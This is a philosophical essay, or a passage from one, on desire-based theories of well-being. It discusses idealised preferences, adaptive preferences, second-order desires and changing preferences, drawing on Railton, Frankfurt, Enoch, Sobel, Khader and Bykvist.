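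Arneson wanted to give people who disagree about how to live a way to compare how well off they are, so that they can judge what justice requires. He argued that his standard stays as close as possible to each person's own view of her welfare without treating as valuable anything she values only through ignorance or confusion. It also means that the state does not have to rank ways of life. He described this conception of the good as "an empty basket", which each person fills with her own considered evaluations.

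### Sadism and envy

Harsanyi also excluded preferences that spring from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. This exclusion is a claim about what people owe one another, not about what is good for the people who have those preferences.

Suppose an envious man wants someone to scratch his neighbour's new car, and would still want it if he were calm and knew everything relevant. This is a true preference by Harsanyi's definition, but Harsanyi ignores it when he calculates social utility, his measure of how well society is doing. He thinks that moral obligations rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige anyone to help him hurt another. He still counts the man as a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality", because the envious part is excluded.

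The man may still gain from seeing the scratch. If true preferences determine welfare, he presumably does, and Harsanyi's measure of social utility then leaves out part of what is good for some people, which is awkward for a utilitarian. Harsanyi cites J. J. C. Smart, another utilitarian, as taking the opposite view, and concedes that a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate would be a major step forward.

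Railton also keeps morality separate from welfare. He would rather call cruel desires morally bad than insist that satisfying them could never be part of anyone's good. Some people might by nature need unappetising things in order to flourish, and he warns against wishful thinking about this. So adopting idealisation may not be enough to deny that Ted Bundy benefited from his murders. One would also need to show that Bundy himself, fully informed, would have wanted to want something else.

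### Judging one's own desires

The methods so far rely mainly on facts and good reasoning. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people also take sides among their own desires when they reflect.

Frankfurt's best-known example is a drug addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain. He also has a second-order desire for his desire to refrain to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt thinks that when the craving wins, this addict can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. Frankfurt contrasts him with an addict who has the same cravings, and may be torn between the drug and something else he wants, but does not care which desire wins.

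Frankfurt was writing about free will and what makes someone a person. He did not offer a theory of welfare, but one could follow from his account. If second-order desires show which desires a person identifies with, then giving the unwilling addict his drug satisfies one of his desires without benefiting him. This would explain why many people feel that the dose does him no good even if he enjoys it.

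The unwilling addict may know all there is to know about the drug, and his craving might survive any number of sessions of Brandt's therapy. It would then pass the test of information but fail the test of approval, because he does not want to be moved by it. Conversely, a man may fully endorse his ambition to become a surgeon, then lose interest after a week in an operating theatre. His ambition fails the test of information even though he approved of it. A theorist who says that only endorsed preferences count therefore has to say whether they must pass one of these tests, and which, or both.

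Railton's account partly combines them, because A+ uses his knowledge to say what he would want A to *want*. Harsanyi combines them when he discusses an addict who decides, after careful thought about the facts, that he would be better off without the drug, but who rarely has the willpower to resist the urge. If the addict seems serious, for instance because he seeks medical help, Harsanyi takes giving up to be his informed preference. If the addict decided just as carefully that he would be better off continuing, Harsanyi would accept that too. Most dying patients in great pain would presumably want to keep taking strong painkillers. But Sigmund Freud refused them in his last illness because he preferred thinking in torment to not thinking clearly, and on Harsanyi's view that preference determined what was best for him.

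Approval is not always a good guide, however. A gay man who grew up in a hostile community may wish he were attracted to women. Love can still do him good, and his shame is not the only part of him that expresses who he really is. An idealiser can answer that second-order desires must also be tested against the facts, and that his shame might not survive if he looked honestly at where it came from and how other gay men live. That is a good answer, but it means that second-order desires have no special authority until they have passed the same test as other desires.

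Voorhoeve still gives a reason to take them seriously, which is that people care about which preferences they have as well as whether the world fits those preferences. A good friend enjoys her friend's company and would also try to do something if she noticed her affection fading. Someone indifferent to his own aims could have plenty of desires, but he could not be committed to a cause or a person in the way that is central to many lives.

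But these commitments can change, and Voorhoeve thinks this is a serious problem for measuring welfare by preferences, even ideally informed ones. He imagines Paul, an artist who would rather struggle at his art than become a rich banker with a banker's values. On a scale where 0 is the worst life Paul can imagine among his options and 1 is the best, he gives the struggling artist's life 0.8 and the successful banker's life 0.3. Paul then drifts into banking anyway, without pressure or deception, and comes to share its values. He now gives the banker's life 1. Counting only his earlier judgement would mean measuring his welfare by values he no longer holds, while counting only his later one would ignore how much he cared, as an artist, about what sort of person he would become. He had enough information both times, so giving him more would not settle which judgement to use.

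### Error and alienation

One of the strongest reasons for idealising preferences is that it explains, without appealing to any outside standard, how people can be wrong about their own good. *On the limits of idealized values* describes a key aim of idealising as making it possible for people to question what they value and get the answer wrong. Wanting something does not settle whether it is worth having. But the person's own response to the facts still corrects the mistake, so nobody has to list the things everyone ought to want.

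Idealisers can claim this advantage only if they keep the list out of their definition of reflection. Greaves and Lederman therefore rule out any condition of "rationality" whose only justification is a prior belief about what is good for people.

The philosopher David Enoch argues that idealisers face a problem even if they keep to this rule. It makes sense to put a fresh battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to improve the watch. Enoch concludes that if desires determine what is good for people, there is no obvious reason to improve the desires.

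Sobel replies that the improvement does aim at accuracy, but about the option rather than its value. In a sense, someone who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart without realising how incompatible they are wants a different marriage from the one she would have. Sobel compares the improvement to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and check that she cannot still taste her toothpaste. These steps help her taste each flavour as it is, and the testers do not need to know beforehand which one she ought to prefer.

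This seems to me the best answer to Enoch, though it justifies less reflection than many idealisers want.

It supports giving the watch buyer an accurate picture of the admiration she would get. But she may be mistaken only about her motive, and learning her real motive would change her view of herself more than her view of the admiration. Discounting her desire because of that mistake requires a further reason, perhaps one like Frankfurt's.

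The other main reason for idealising is that it keeps a person's good from being alien to them. Actualists claim the same advantage for their own theory, and Enoch thinks that only actual desires can connect a person's good to the person. Sobel finds this hard to believe. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and would be very odd to refuse on the ground that any desires they formed after hearing the answer would not be their own. If someone would love butter pecan ice cream on trying it, it suits him even though he does not want it yet, because the facts about it would appeal to him as he already is.

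That reply is convincing for ice cream, where one spoonful is enough, but less so when someone would have to change a great deal before the facts mattered to him, as Paul would before he cared about banking.

Dorsey argues that critics and defenders have both overlooked how many purposes idealisation can serve. Dorsey thinks that subjectivism does require it, to find out what a person really values rather than to replace their attitudes with better-informed ones. Suppose a woman says she values winning at chess above all, yet she talks most warmly about hard games she lost and takes little pleasure in easy victories. If she thought it through, she might realise that what she values is being challenged. On Dorsey's approach, this reflection would uncover a value she already has. A taste she would acquire only after years of training is different, because nothing in her present outlook amounts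 to valuing it.

### Advisers who despise the people they advise

Heathwood points out that Railton's adviser, who knows vastly more than the person he advises, might be so contemptuous of that person's ignorance and poor taste that he wishes them ill. Griffin's adviser might think, "If I'm ever that ignorant and uncultivated, then shoot me". Pity could be just as harmful if the adviser thought so limited a life was hardly worth continuing. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that death was good for Griffin because he had never learned to like caviar.

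Railton's wording offers some protection against the adviser's contempt. He asks what the adviser would want to want if he were in A's place, with A's tastes and A's life to lead, rather than what should happen to some inferior stranger. Someone who expects to live a life himself has more reason to care how it goes, and it is less natural for him to feel contempt for the person living it. But people can despise themselves, and the remark about being shot is a wish about the speaker's own future.

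Arneson considered a more direct remedy, stipulating that the adviser aims only to advance the well-being of the person he advises. Heathwood objects that this is circular, because it explains what is good for a person as what someone who wanted what is good for that person would want for them.

Railton's account suggests another reply. He admits that giving someone full information may disturb their psychology and so distort the interests it is meant to reveal, much as asking people about their preferences can alter the answers. If the adviser's role is only to detect facts about the person he advises, then his contempt for that person is a disturbance of this kind, and the person's good does not depend on it. But it is hard to say which of his reactions are disturbances. His distaste for milk on Lonnie's behalf is supposed to reveal something about Lonnie, while his contempt for Lonnie's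 ignorance is not. To draw that line without assuming what is good for Lonnie, an idealiser could count only reactions that depend on how things would go for Lonnie, judged by Lonnie's own concerns, and discard those that depend on comparing him with the adviser. This rules out the adviser's wish to have Lonnie shot. It also makes Lonnie's good depend more on his actual concerns than the adviser's superior knowledge might have suggested.

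## The case for a standard outside the person's wants

If poverty or domination has narrowed what a person cares about, both desire theories still rely on her narrowed wants. Actualism counts them as they are, while idealisation starts from them and adds facts. Some critics conclude that nobody can judge how well she is doing from her wants alone, even the ones she would endorse on reflection.

### The fox and the grapes

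Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) starts from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A utilitarian who measures welfare by satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he doesn't want them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he cannot have them, so his not wanting them is a poor reason to keep them from him. Elster, who introduced the term "adaptive preference", asks why such preferences should decide what is just if people tend to adjust their hopes to what is possible for them.

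If the fox falsely believes the grapes are sour, an idealiser can easily answer that tasting one would correct him. But the fox may instead have lost his taste for sweet fruit, and then he could know everything about grapes and still not want any.

The economist Amartya Sen was concerned with people who, after long poverty or domination, have learned to want little and to be pleased with small mercies. One of his examples is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although Sen considered widows the more deprived group. The survey recorded how people judged their health, not what they wanted, but someone who does not think she is ill is unlikely to want a doctor. The example is also a problem for hedonists, since people can become cheerful about very little.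 LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes adaptation as a common reason for rejecting the view that well-being is happiness.

Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and, until a government programme reached them, apparently no sense that anything was wrong. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She proposes a list of central capabilities, things everyone should be able to do or be, such as being healthy and taking part in politics. She accepts that this goes against what many men have wanted for women and, more controversially, against what many women seem to want for themselves.

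Nussbaum tries to avoid paternalism by saying that governments should make people able to do the things on her list without requiring them to do so. For example, a woman who has the right to vote can still choose not to. Nussbaum concedes that this only partly avoids the problem, because her list relies on an ideal of critical reasoning that many people do not follow in their own lives.

### Endorsing a limited life

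Suppose a woman called Asha left school at ten and has always eaten after her husband and sons, taking what they leave. A health worker explains what this is doing to her body, and Asha believes her. Asha spends a month in the city with a cousin who has a job and eats with her own husband. She comes home thinking that the cousin's household is cold and that a good wife eats last. She also approves of her own wish to be a good wife, so her preference passes both a test of information and a test like Frankfurt's.

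An idealiser could say that Asha has not reflected enough. Brandt expected his therapy to weaken desires that came from childhood deprivation. It may do so for many people, but this is a prediction about psychology, and it may not hold for Asha, who judges the facts by standards she learned in the same household where she acquired the preference. Railton's adviser would know far more than she does, but might still share her idea of a good wife.

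Better options may not always change such preferences. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses poor women who still prefer a subordinate position after getting small loans meant to free them from it. *Beyond Adaptive Preferences* questions the assumption that people naturally move towards flourishing once nobody imposes anything on them.

The idealiser could add a condition, for example that only preferences formed in decent circumstances count. But someone then has to say which circumstances are decent, which is hard to do without already having a view about what is good for people.

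### Khader's definition

Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), openly relies on such a view. She calls a preference adaptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
2. The person formed it in conditions that do not favour basic flourishing.
3. We believe that scrutinising it, and experiencing better conditions, might persuade the person to change it.

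The watch buyer's preference does not qualify, because people can flourish while showing off. The fox's preference probably does in La Fontaine's version, which Elster quotes, because the fox is almost dying of hunger. It would not qualify if he were well fed.

Elster thought adaptive preferences irrational because people form them without being aware of the process. Khader disagrees, because she thinks people who have them often choose reasonably from the options available. She also denies that they generally fail to want what is good for them. Asha, for example, might accept the smallest portion at dinner and still fight hard to keep her daughter in school.

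Khader's approach is a form of perfectionism, the view that some ways of living are better for people than others whether or not they want them. She keeps her idea of flourishing vague and minimal and wants outsiders to work out the details with the people they hope to help.

The third condition depends on what the person might come to think, so this is less of an outside standard than it first appears. If nothing would ever persuade Asha to change her preference, it is not adaptive by this definition, although it harms her just as much. Khader admits that people who really do not prefer flourishing are the difficult cases for her theory.

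### When adaptation is reasonable

Outsiders can easily see an adaptive preference where there is none. A woman may stay with a violent husband because she would otherwise be homeless, but this does not show that she prefers living with him to having a safe home of her own. Khader also describes a woman who accepts the risk of HIV rather than anger her husband by refusing unprotected sex. She does not want the risk, but she needs the income and physical safety that he could take away. Outsiders may also fail to recognise an unfamiliar way of flourishing, such as that of a contented monk.

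Both women have many wants that their circumstances frustrate, so an ordinary desire theory can explain why they are badly off. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* attributes to Harriet Baber the similar view that such women are choosing rationally under constraints. This view is much less plausible for Asha, who would eat last even if nobody would punish her for eating earlier.

The book's reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* sees little reason to call the preference behind a choice adaptive if the choice is rational and only the conditions need to change. The reviewer also objects to Khader's argument that these preferences do not show a lack of autonomy, because although it may be disrespectful to tell people to abandon their culture, it does not follow that their preferences are autonomous.

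People can also benefit from adapting their wants to their circumstances. La Fontaine ends his fable by suggesting that the fox did better than if he had complained. If a dancer ruins her knee and comes to love teaching, few people would want her to go back to longing for the stage. Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators would dismiss such preferences altogether. So the fact that a preference arose from a lack of options does not show that satisfying it is worthless.

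Begon (2015) argues in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* that a preference can be an unreliable guide to someone's fair share even if there is nothing irrational about it, and applies this to disability. Suppose a man who cannot walk has stopped wanting to visit a library that can be entered only by stairs. He may be happy reading at home, but the city could still owe him a ramp.

### Lemaire's alternative

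Lemaire (2016), in *A Stringent but Critical Actualist Subjectivism about Well-Being*, tries to explain what is wrong in cases like Asha's without idealising her wants or bringing in an outside standard. Lemaire sets three requirements for a subjectivist theory of welfare. It must leave room for criticising what people currently want. It must count a thing as good for a person only if it would matter to that person as they are now. And it must count whatever does matter to a person as good for them to some extent.

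Lemaire describes a young man who is wildly enthusiastic about becoming a philosopher but badly misunderstands the career and gets upset when anyone tries to correct him. Many idealisers would say the career is not good for him, because he would not want it if he understood it. Lemaire says it is good for him now, since he loves talking about philosophy and imagining his future. Treating his enthusiasm as worthless would, in Lemaire's view, be unacceptably paternalistic. Lemaire admits this argument will not persuade people who reject subjectivism.

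Lemaire thinks a person's present wants determine what is good for them now, but that people can still criticise those wants by comparing whole sets of wants. A different set might bring someone more good in future, and it may be worth acquiring if the gain outweighs the burden of changing. Lemaire later argued that subjectivism without idealisation can explain why the welfare of people with adaptive preferences should not be limited to satisfying those preferences. Comparing sets of wants suggests how it could. Asha's pride in being a good wife counts for something, but if she had enough food, some schooling and friends outside the house, she might want much more and get it.

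For Lemaire, one set of wants can be better than another because it is easier to satisfy. If nothing in Asha's village is going to change, the easiest wants to satisfy may be the resigned ones she already has. Perhaps she is better off resigned than bitter. But Lemaire's view would also let a landlord claim to improve his tenants' lives by teaching them to want less.

### The desire machine

Forrester's *The Desire Machine* (2024) takes the landlord's idea to its extreme. It describes a machine that performs minor brain surgery to make a person want everything that actually happens. After the surgery, she has no frustrated desires and enjoys whatever occurs. But because she never wants anything to be different, she loses any reason to act and sinks into lethargy.

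Forrester models the desire machine on Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people any experiences they like, though nothing they seem to be doing is real. Most people think that plugging in would be bad for them, which counts against hedonism. A desire theorist can agree, because plugging in leaves people's desires about the real world unsatisfied. But after a person uses the desire machine, her desires really are satisfied, so Heathwood's simple theory implies that using it is very good for her. Restricting the theory to what attracts her does not avoid this result, since the machine can make everything attract her.

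Idealisation gives different answers depending on which outlook it starts from. The woman would probably want to keep her friends, plans and complaints if we idealise her outlook from before the operation. If we idealise her outlook from afterwards, she may know every fact about the surgery and still be delighted with it. To get the answer most people want, an idealiser has to explain why the earlier outlook should prevail.

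Forrester doubts that people's own desires should always be the standard for judging changes in what they want. If people judged every change by the desires they had beforehand, they should never have given up what they wanted as children. But judging a change by the new desires favours wants that are easy to satisfy. By that standard, a person choosing between wanting to go to Mars and wanting to take up woodworking should choose woodworking, and the best thing to want is whatever has already happened.

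A desire theorist could require that changes to a person's desires make them more coherent, for instance by removing conflicts between what she wants and what she wants to want. Forrester objects that someone with no desires is perfectly coherent, and that an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of those she had at five. At most, the coherence requirement shows that she ought not to enter the machine, not that she would be worse off inside it.

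Some philosophers avoid the problem the machine raises by holding that it is good to satisfy the desires people have but not to create satisfied ones. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* defends this view with a case adapted from Arneson. A man who loves his husband, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking could take a pill that makes him abandon them all and want only to read about science, which would satisfy him even more. The essay argues that taking the pill could be worse for him if he would rather not. This is persuasive about the pill, but the view makes Asha's case harder. Her existing desires are the narrowed ones, so helping her to want more, and then to get it, would not in itself benefit her. The view also implies that introducing a friend to a hobby he comes to love does not in itself benefit him.

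Forrester prefers an outside standard. A desire is fitting when its object is worth wanting, just as fear is fitting when its object is dangerous. On this view, the more fitting a desire is, the more its satisfaction adds to welfare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman has 20 satisfied desires of equal strength before the operation, with an average fittingness of 0.7, and 100 afterwards, with an average of 0.1. Her welfare falls from 14 to 10 because she now wants everything, including injustices and her own idleness.

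What is fitting can vary from one creature to another, since it is fitting for a dog to want dog food but not for its owner. But the standard no longer comes only from what the individual wants, and Forrester accepts that this abandons pure subjectivism. An actualist could reply that the woman is well off but has become less admirable, since virtue and achievement are separate from welfare. This reply has some appeal because Forrester finds her pitiable partly for the kind of person she has become. It is less convincing when one imagines choosing the operation for one's own child.

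### Whose standard?

Someone who uses an outside standard to help others has to decide what is worth wanting, and the people they help may disagree. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a dilemma for anyone who tries to promote other people's welfare impartially. The helper can give people whatever they would most want on reflection, including things that have nothing to do with their own lives. Otherwise, the helper will sometimes follow a theory of welfare into doing something those people would not choose even after careful thought.

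Carlsmith would rather have a friend raise humanity's chance of reaching a utopia by five percentage points than send a ticket for a luxury cruise, even if the utopia came too late for Carlsmith to see. A friend who sends the ticket for Carlsmith's sake overrules a considered and harmless wish. In another example, Billy, a young boy, wants an Xbox much more than a guide to wildflowers, but his grandmother buys the guide because she thinks it will be better for him.

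If some facts about what is good for Billy do not depend on anyone's attitudes, his grandmother could be right about them, and the remaining question is whether she may act on them. Carlsmith thinks the problem is worse for people who deny that such facts exist. On their view, the grandmother is choosing by her own values, which are no more correct than Billy's.

Giving everyone what they would want on reflection has strange results. Carlsmith imagines beings in distant star systems who want only that there be more paperclips, and would still want this however long they thought about it. If there were enough of them, the best way to help would be to build paperclip factories instead of saving human lives, even if the beings never found out. Enough sadists, all wanting someone to suffer in a patch of desert they will never see, could make that suffering the right choice too. Harsanyi would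 exclude the sadists' preferences as malicious, but that means judging them by his own values, which the approach was supposed to avoid. Excluding malicious preferences also wouldn't solve the paperclip case, because wanting paperclips isn't malicious.

Carlsmith accepts imposing some values on people as the lesser evil. He compares a helper who does this to Johnny Appleseed, who planted apple trees whether or not a farmer would have preferred cherries. The helper need not force anything on anyone, and Carlsmith would usually let Billy have the Xbox. Khader works out the details of flourishing with the people concerned, which should also reduce the conflict, though not with someone like Asha if she never comes to agree.

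Theories that judge welfare only by a person's own desires can lead to the same conflict. On Heathwood's later view, the man who gave up the last slice of pizza would have been better off eating it. A friend acting purely for his good would therefore insist that he take it, even though he had thought about it and wanted someone else to have it.

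## Whether the right kind of reflection can be specified

An idealiser can accept the man's choice to give up the last slice of pizza, since he thought about it and stood by it. But he might have chosen differently after a year's thought, or if he had reflected while hungry. Sidgwick's forecast, Brandt's therapy and Railton's adviser involve different conditions for reflection, and each could give a different answer for the same person. Anyone who says that only endorsed preferences count needs a reason to prefer one set of conditions, and that reason must not depend on already knowing what is good for the person.

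### Enoch's challenge

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch argued that idealisers have no such reason. His comparison with the watch is the first step of a longer argument:

1. A fresh battery can make a watch more accurate only because the time does not depend on the reading.
2. Idealisers think that a person's desires make things good for her. They do not think that her desires detect what was good for her anyway.
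3. So they cannot justify improving the conditions in which she forms her desires by saying that better conditions make her desires more accurate about what is good for her.
4. They need some other justification, and the ones on offer either fail or give up the idea that desires make things good.

Sobel describes Enoch's replies to other justifications for idealising desires. One is that idealised desires give the right results. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that one could construct many theories to fit the same results, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Another justification is based on ordinary practice. For example, someone unsure about a job offer tries to imagine the work in detail, and trusts her reaction more once she has. Enoch answers that people do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact to get right. If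 so, the practice supports treating reflection as evidence of what is good, but not the idea that reflection makes it good.

Enoch makes an exception for idealisers who admit they are revising ordinary thought about value. They can say that people are wrong to assume there are independent facts about value, and that the best available replacement is what a person would want if she were well informed. Sobel points out that idealisers, including Brandt and Railton, have typically offered their theories as revisions of this kind. So the objection threatens fewer theories than it first seems to.

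Sobel's own answer is that the improvement is meant to give a person an accurate idea of the option, not of its value, which he illustrates with the ice-cream test. If what matters is whether she wants something, it is hardly arbitrary to check that she has the right thing in mind. He also answers the suspicion that idealisers have rigged the procedure to get the results they like. Critics often complain that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want, and someone rigging a procedure would hardly choose one with unknowable results.

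Enoch was not persuaded by Sobel's answer. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, he returns to the fact that philosophers who base value on people's responses rarely count all actual responses, and privilege some of them instead. Sobel's answer explains why they privilege desires based on an accurate picture of their object, but not why reflection should also make people calmer, more consistent or more aware of their motives. A jealous man, for example, may have an accurate picture of the revenge he wants without being calm.

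Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, says that a legitimate procedure must not assume that some things are worthier of desire than others. He recognises that this is not enough, because a rule that counted only the desires people have on Tuesdays would also meet this condition. The procedure must also bring out what the person really cares about. He admits that philosophers have "perhaps not fully understood" what makes a procedure neutral in the right way, and he does not expect everyone to agree that his own method finds people's true concerns.

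In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2026) defends idealisation about reasons for action, where Enoch's objection also applies. One of Jurjako's replies accepts that idealisation may require revising ordinary assumptions about reasons, just as the science of vision may give people grounds to rethink the common view that objects have colours whether or not anyone can see them. The other reply denies that ordinary people assume independent facts, and cites surveys in which their judgements about morality do not clearly fit that assumption. For Jurjako, the main point of idealising is to separate the reasons people have from those they only seem to have. That justifies having some ideal conditions, but many different sets of conditions would distinguish the two, with different results.

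### Knowing what every life would be like

Sobel's requirement that people have their options accurately in mind is very demanding when the options are whole lives. Sobel himself, David Velleman, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb were among the critics in the 1980s and 1990s who doubted that anyone could accurately forecast every life open to them.

One of Sobel's examples is a first kiss. To compare all the first kisses she might have had, a person would need to know what each would have been like. But after one, she can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone. The order of her experiences changes what they are like, so no order would let her experience every kiss as a first kiss.

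Whole lives raise the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a woman could either spend her life in a secluded religious community or become a war reporter. The experience of the secluded life depends partly on knowing little about the world outside. An adviser who remembers a dozen wars cannot feel the calm of someone who has never seen one. The adviser could perhaps live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and get all the memories back at the end. But the adviser's verdict would then depend on how a mind reacts to suddenly remembering hundreds of incompatible lives, and it is hard to see why that reaction should determine which life is better for the woman.

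The way facts are presented may also affect what someone prefers on reflection. Brandt wanted people to bring the facts vividly to mind, but a table of casualty figures, a film and a friend's account of one death may all be accurate and still lead the same person to different preferences. Requiring the presentation to be as vivid as possible does not help much, since someone could make either side of a question more vivid.

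The adviser's character is another problem, because people often need a particular temperament to appreciate a particular life. A shy man may love evenings alone as a gregarious man never could, and an adviser who could appreciate both men's lives would have to be unlike either of them. The adviser would also need a mind far larger than any human one to know every relevant fact. It might then recommend a way of life for reasons it could not explain in terms the person understood. The person might accept that she would agree if she became like the adviser, and still wonder why that should matter to her now.

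An adviser can be unlike the person and still be suitable. Jurjako borrows a case from the philosopher Michael Smith, in which a man loses so badly at squash that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A fully rational version of him would walk over and shake hands. But if the man tried that in his present state, he might well hit his opponent, so the rational version would advise him to leave the court politely. The advice is good partly because the adviser is calmer than he is. It also serves aims that the man would recognise as his own once he had cooled down. If the adviser were incomprehensible to him, there would be no guarantee of this.

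The same method would give odd results for animals. In principle one could enlarge a dog's mind until it understood everything, but few owners would consult the resulting creature about whether the dog should have an operation. An idealiser could reply that people are different because they already ask themselves what they should want. That seems fair, but it supports deferring to an adviser only while the adviser is still answering the questions the person was asking.

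Some desire theorists avoid comparing lives from a single viewpoint. As Sobel explains, Heathwood and Lin can assess each life separately, by how strong the desires in it are and how far they are satisfied, and then compare the totals. Nobody has to hold both the community and the war in mind. But this gives up the main attraction of idealisation, which was that the comparison depended on what the woman would choose if she understood both lives.

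### A novel that turns its readers into egoists

A more modest kind of reflection might not require knowing everything, but the question of what it should include would remain. Suppose a novel with no false claims or bad arguments reliably turns its readers into egoists, who care only about their own interests. It would have this effect on Nadia, who spends most of her free time volunteering at a hospice. If the right kind of reflection includes reading the novel, she would not endorse her wish to volunteer, but otherwise she would.

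Nadia now thinks the book would corrupt her, but after reading it she would say it had opened her eyes. She might look for a general test that separates persuasion from manipulation, such as whether the same technique could have convinced her of anything. Hypnosis would fail that test, but the novel might well pass, because it would persuade her through its ideas about living for oneself. Some harmless attachments would also fail, since most people who love their home town would have loved another if they had grown up there.

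An idealiser could try to specify the procedure without asking what Nadia thinks of it, most naturally by requiring full information, so that she has nothing left to learn. But she could know both that she would become an egoist if she read the novel and that she would remain devoted to the hospice if she did not, and still have to decide which of these possible selves to trust. The same difficulty arises when her wants conflict. If knowing a few facts cannot settle what she should want for its own sake, it is not clear why knowing all of them could.

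The idealiser could add further conditions, but each favours some wants over others. Calm reflection tends to weaken anger and infatuation, and the idealiser would have to explain why this is an improvement and not a distortion. If the procedure requires empathy, Nadia will probably keep volunteering, but an egoist will complain that the idealiser added empathy to get that result. Even asking her to balance general principles against her judgements about particular cases leaves open how much weight to give each. Scientists can defend their preference for simple theories by pointing to simple theories that turned out to be true, but people who think that desires make things good have no comparable record.

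Nadia's own standards might determine which kind of reflection counts. Rosati suggested something like this in a view she called two-tier internalism. As Sobel describes it, the desires that count are those people would have under conditions they themselves accept as authoritative, at least when sober and aware. Nadia does not accept the novel as a guide, so it is excluded, and nobody imposes someone else's idea of reflection on her.

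This works less well for people whose standards are unsettled or bad. Someone might trust his gut about love and a list of pros and cons about work, but have no view about which to use when the two conflict. A member of a cult might accept only reflection that his leader supervises, so his standards would never require him to face the facts that might free him. People also don't usually treat their own standards as beyond criticism. Someone who believes in strict impartiality may discover that it requires him to care no more about his daughter than about a stranger's child. He could give up his special love for her, but he could also reasonably conclude that he had put too much faith in impartiality.

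Saying that the cult member would choose better standards if he reflected properly is circular, because the idealiser has yet to explain what counts as reflecting properly. The idealiser could require only that a procedure lead people to approve of that same procedure, but too many procedures would meet this requirement. Nadia, for example, will approve of the way she reflected whether or not it included reading the novel. The cult's training would probably meet the requirement too.

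Adding more checks does not obviously help. If a person's ten years of careful thought might contain a mistake, she could spend another hundred years reviewing it, but the review might contain mistakes too. In practice she would stop when she ran out of time or patience. An idealiser who says that the result of reflection *makes* something good for her needs a stopping point that is not just a matter of convenience.

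### Whether a desire about desires should have the last word

When Nadia rejects the novel, she relies on a second-order desire, the desire to keep wanting to help people. Frankfurt's unwilling addict has one too. Many idealisers let second-order desires overrule the desires they are about, but second-order desires are still desires, and it is not obvious why they should have this authority. Sobel notes that Smith has raised this objection to theories that base reasons on desires, arguing that such theories give no grounds for favouring a second-order desire over whichever desire is stronger.

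An unwilling addict wishes he did not want the drug, and a gay man might wish he were attracted to women. In each case a second-order desire opposes a first-order one. Yet many people would say that the addict's wish expresses who he really is, while the gay man's wish was instilled by his upbringing. If they are right in both cases, being second-order cannot be what gives a desire authority.

The difference may lie in what each wish depends on. The addict's wish to lose his craving protects other things he wants, and he would probably mind the craving much less if the drug left his health, money and plans intact. The gay man's wish to be different may depend on a belief that his attraction to men is wrong, and he would probably lose the wish if he gave up that belief.

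Learning how other gay men live might change the man's belief, but he might also get all such facts right and still regard the attraction as wrong. Correcting him would then require a moral judgement that does not come from his own desires, which an idealiser who wants a neutral procedure cannot use. An idealiser could instead point out that by suppressing the attraction he would lose love, companionship and other things he presumably wants. This is a good reason to side with the attraction, but the idealiser would then be weighing all the man's desires against one another, much as Heathwood does, without giving any of them extra authority for being about another desire.

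It can even be unclear which desire is about the other. The man might feel immediate disgust at the thought of sex with another man but wish he didn't, because he likes one of his male friends so much. The disgust is then first-order and the wish to be free of it second-order, so a rule that favoured second-order desires would now favour the attraction. He may well have both second-order desires at once, wishing to be free of the attraction and of the disgust.

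Some second-order desires are also too trivial to reveal anyone's true self. A night-shift worker who hates coffee may wish he liked it, because it would keep him awake. He finds his dislike of coffee inconvenient, but he is not alienated from it.

### When the choice changes the person who judges it

Any reflection starts from some outlook, and large decisions can change a person's outlook. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines a philosopher who can either take a teaching post in Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler. Whichever he chooses, he will come to prefer it. In another example, a person will come to prefer the option they did not choose. If they marry, they will adopt high ideals of marriage, find their own disappointing and prefer to be single. If they stay single, they will be less demanding and prefer to be married.

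Suppose the preferences the man actually ends up with, as a fiddler or a philosopher, determine which life is better for him. Then whichever place he goes to, Oxford or Sweden, is better for him. Bykvist objects that this theory can't help him decide, because he would have to know where he was going before he could work out where he ought to go, and by then there would be no point in thinking about it.

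Bykvist also shows that two principles that sound harmless can contradict each other. The first is that a life is good for someone if and only if she would favour it while living it. The second is that one life is better for her than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she lived. In his numerical example, a positive number means she favours a life, a negative number means she disfavours it, and zero means she is indifferent.

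| | Her attitude to life A | Her attitude to life B |
|---|---|---|
| If she lives A | 0 | −2 |
| If she lives B | 8 | 6 |

She would be indifferent to A while living it, so A is not good for her, but she would favour B while living it, so B is good for her. A life that is not good for her cannot be better than one that is, so A is not better than B. But each row gives A a higher number than B, so she prefers A whichever life she lives, and so A is better by the second principle.

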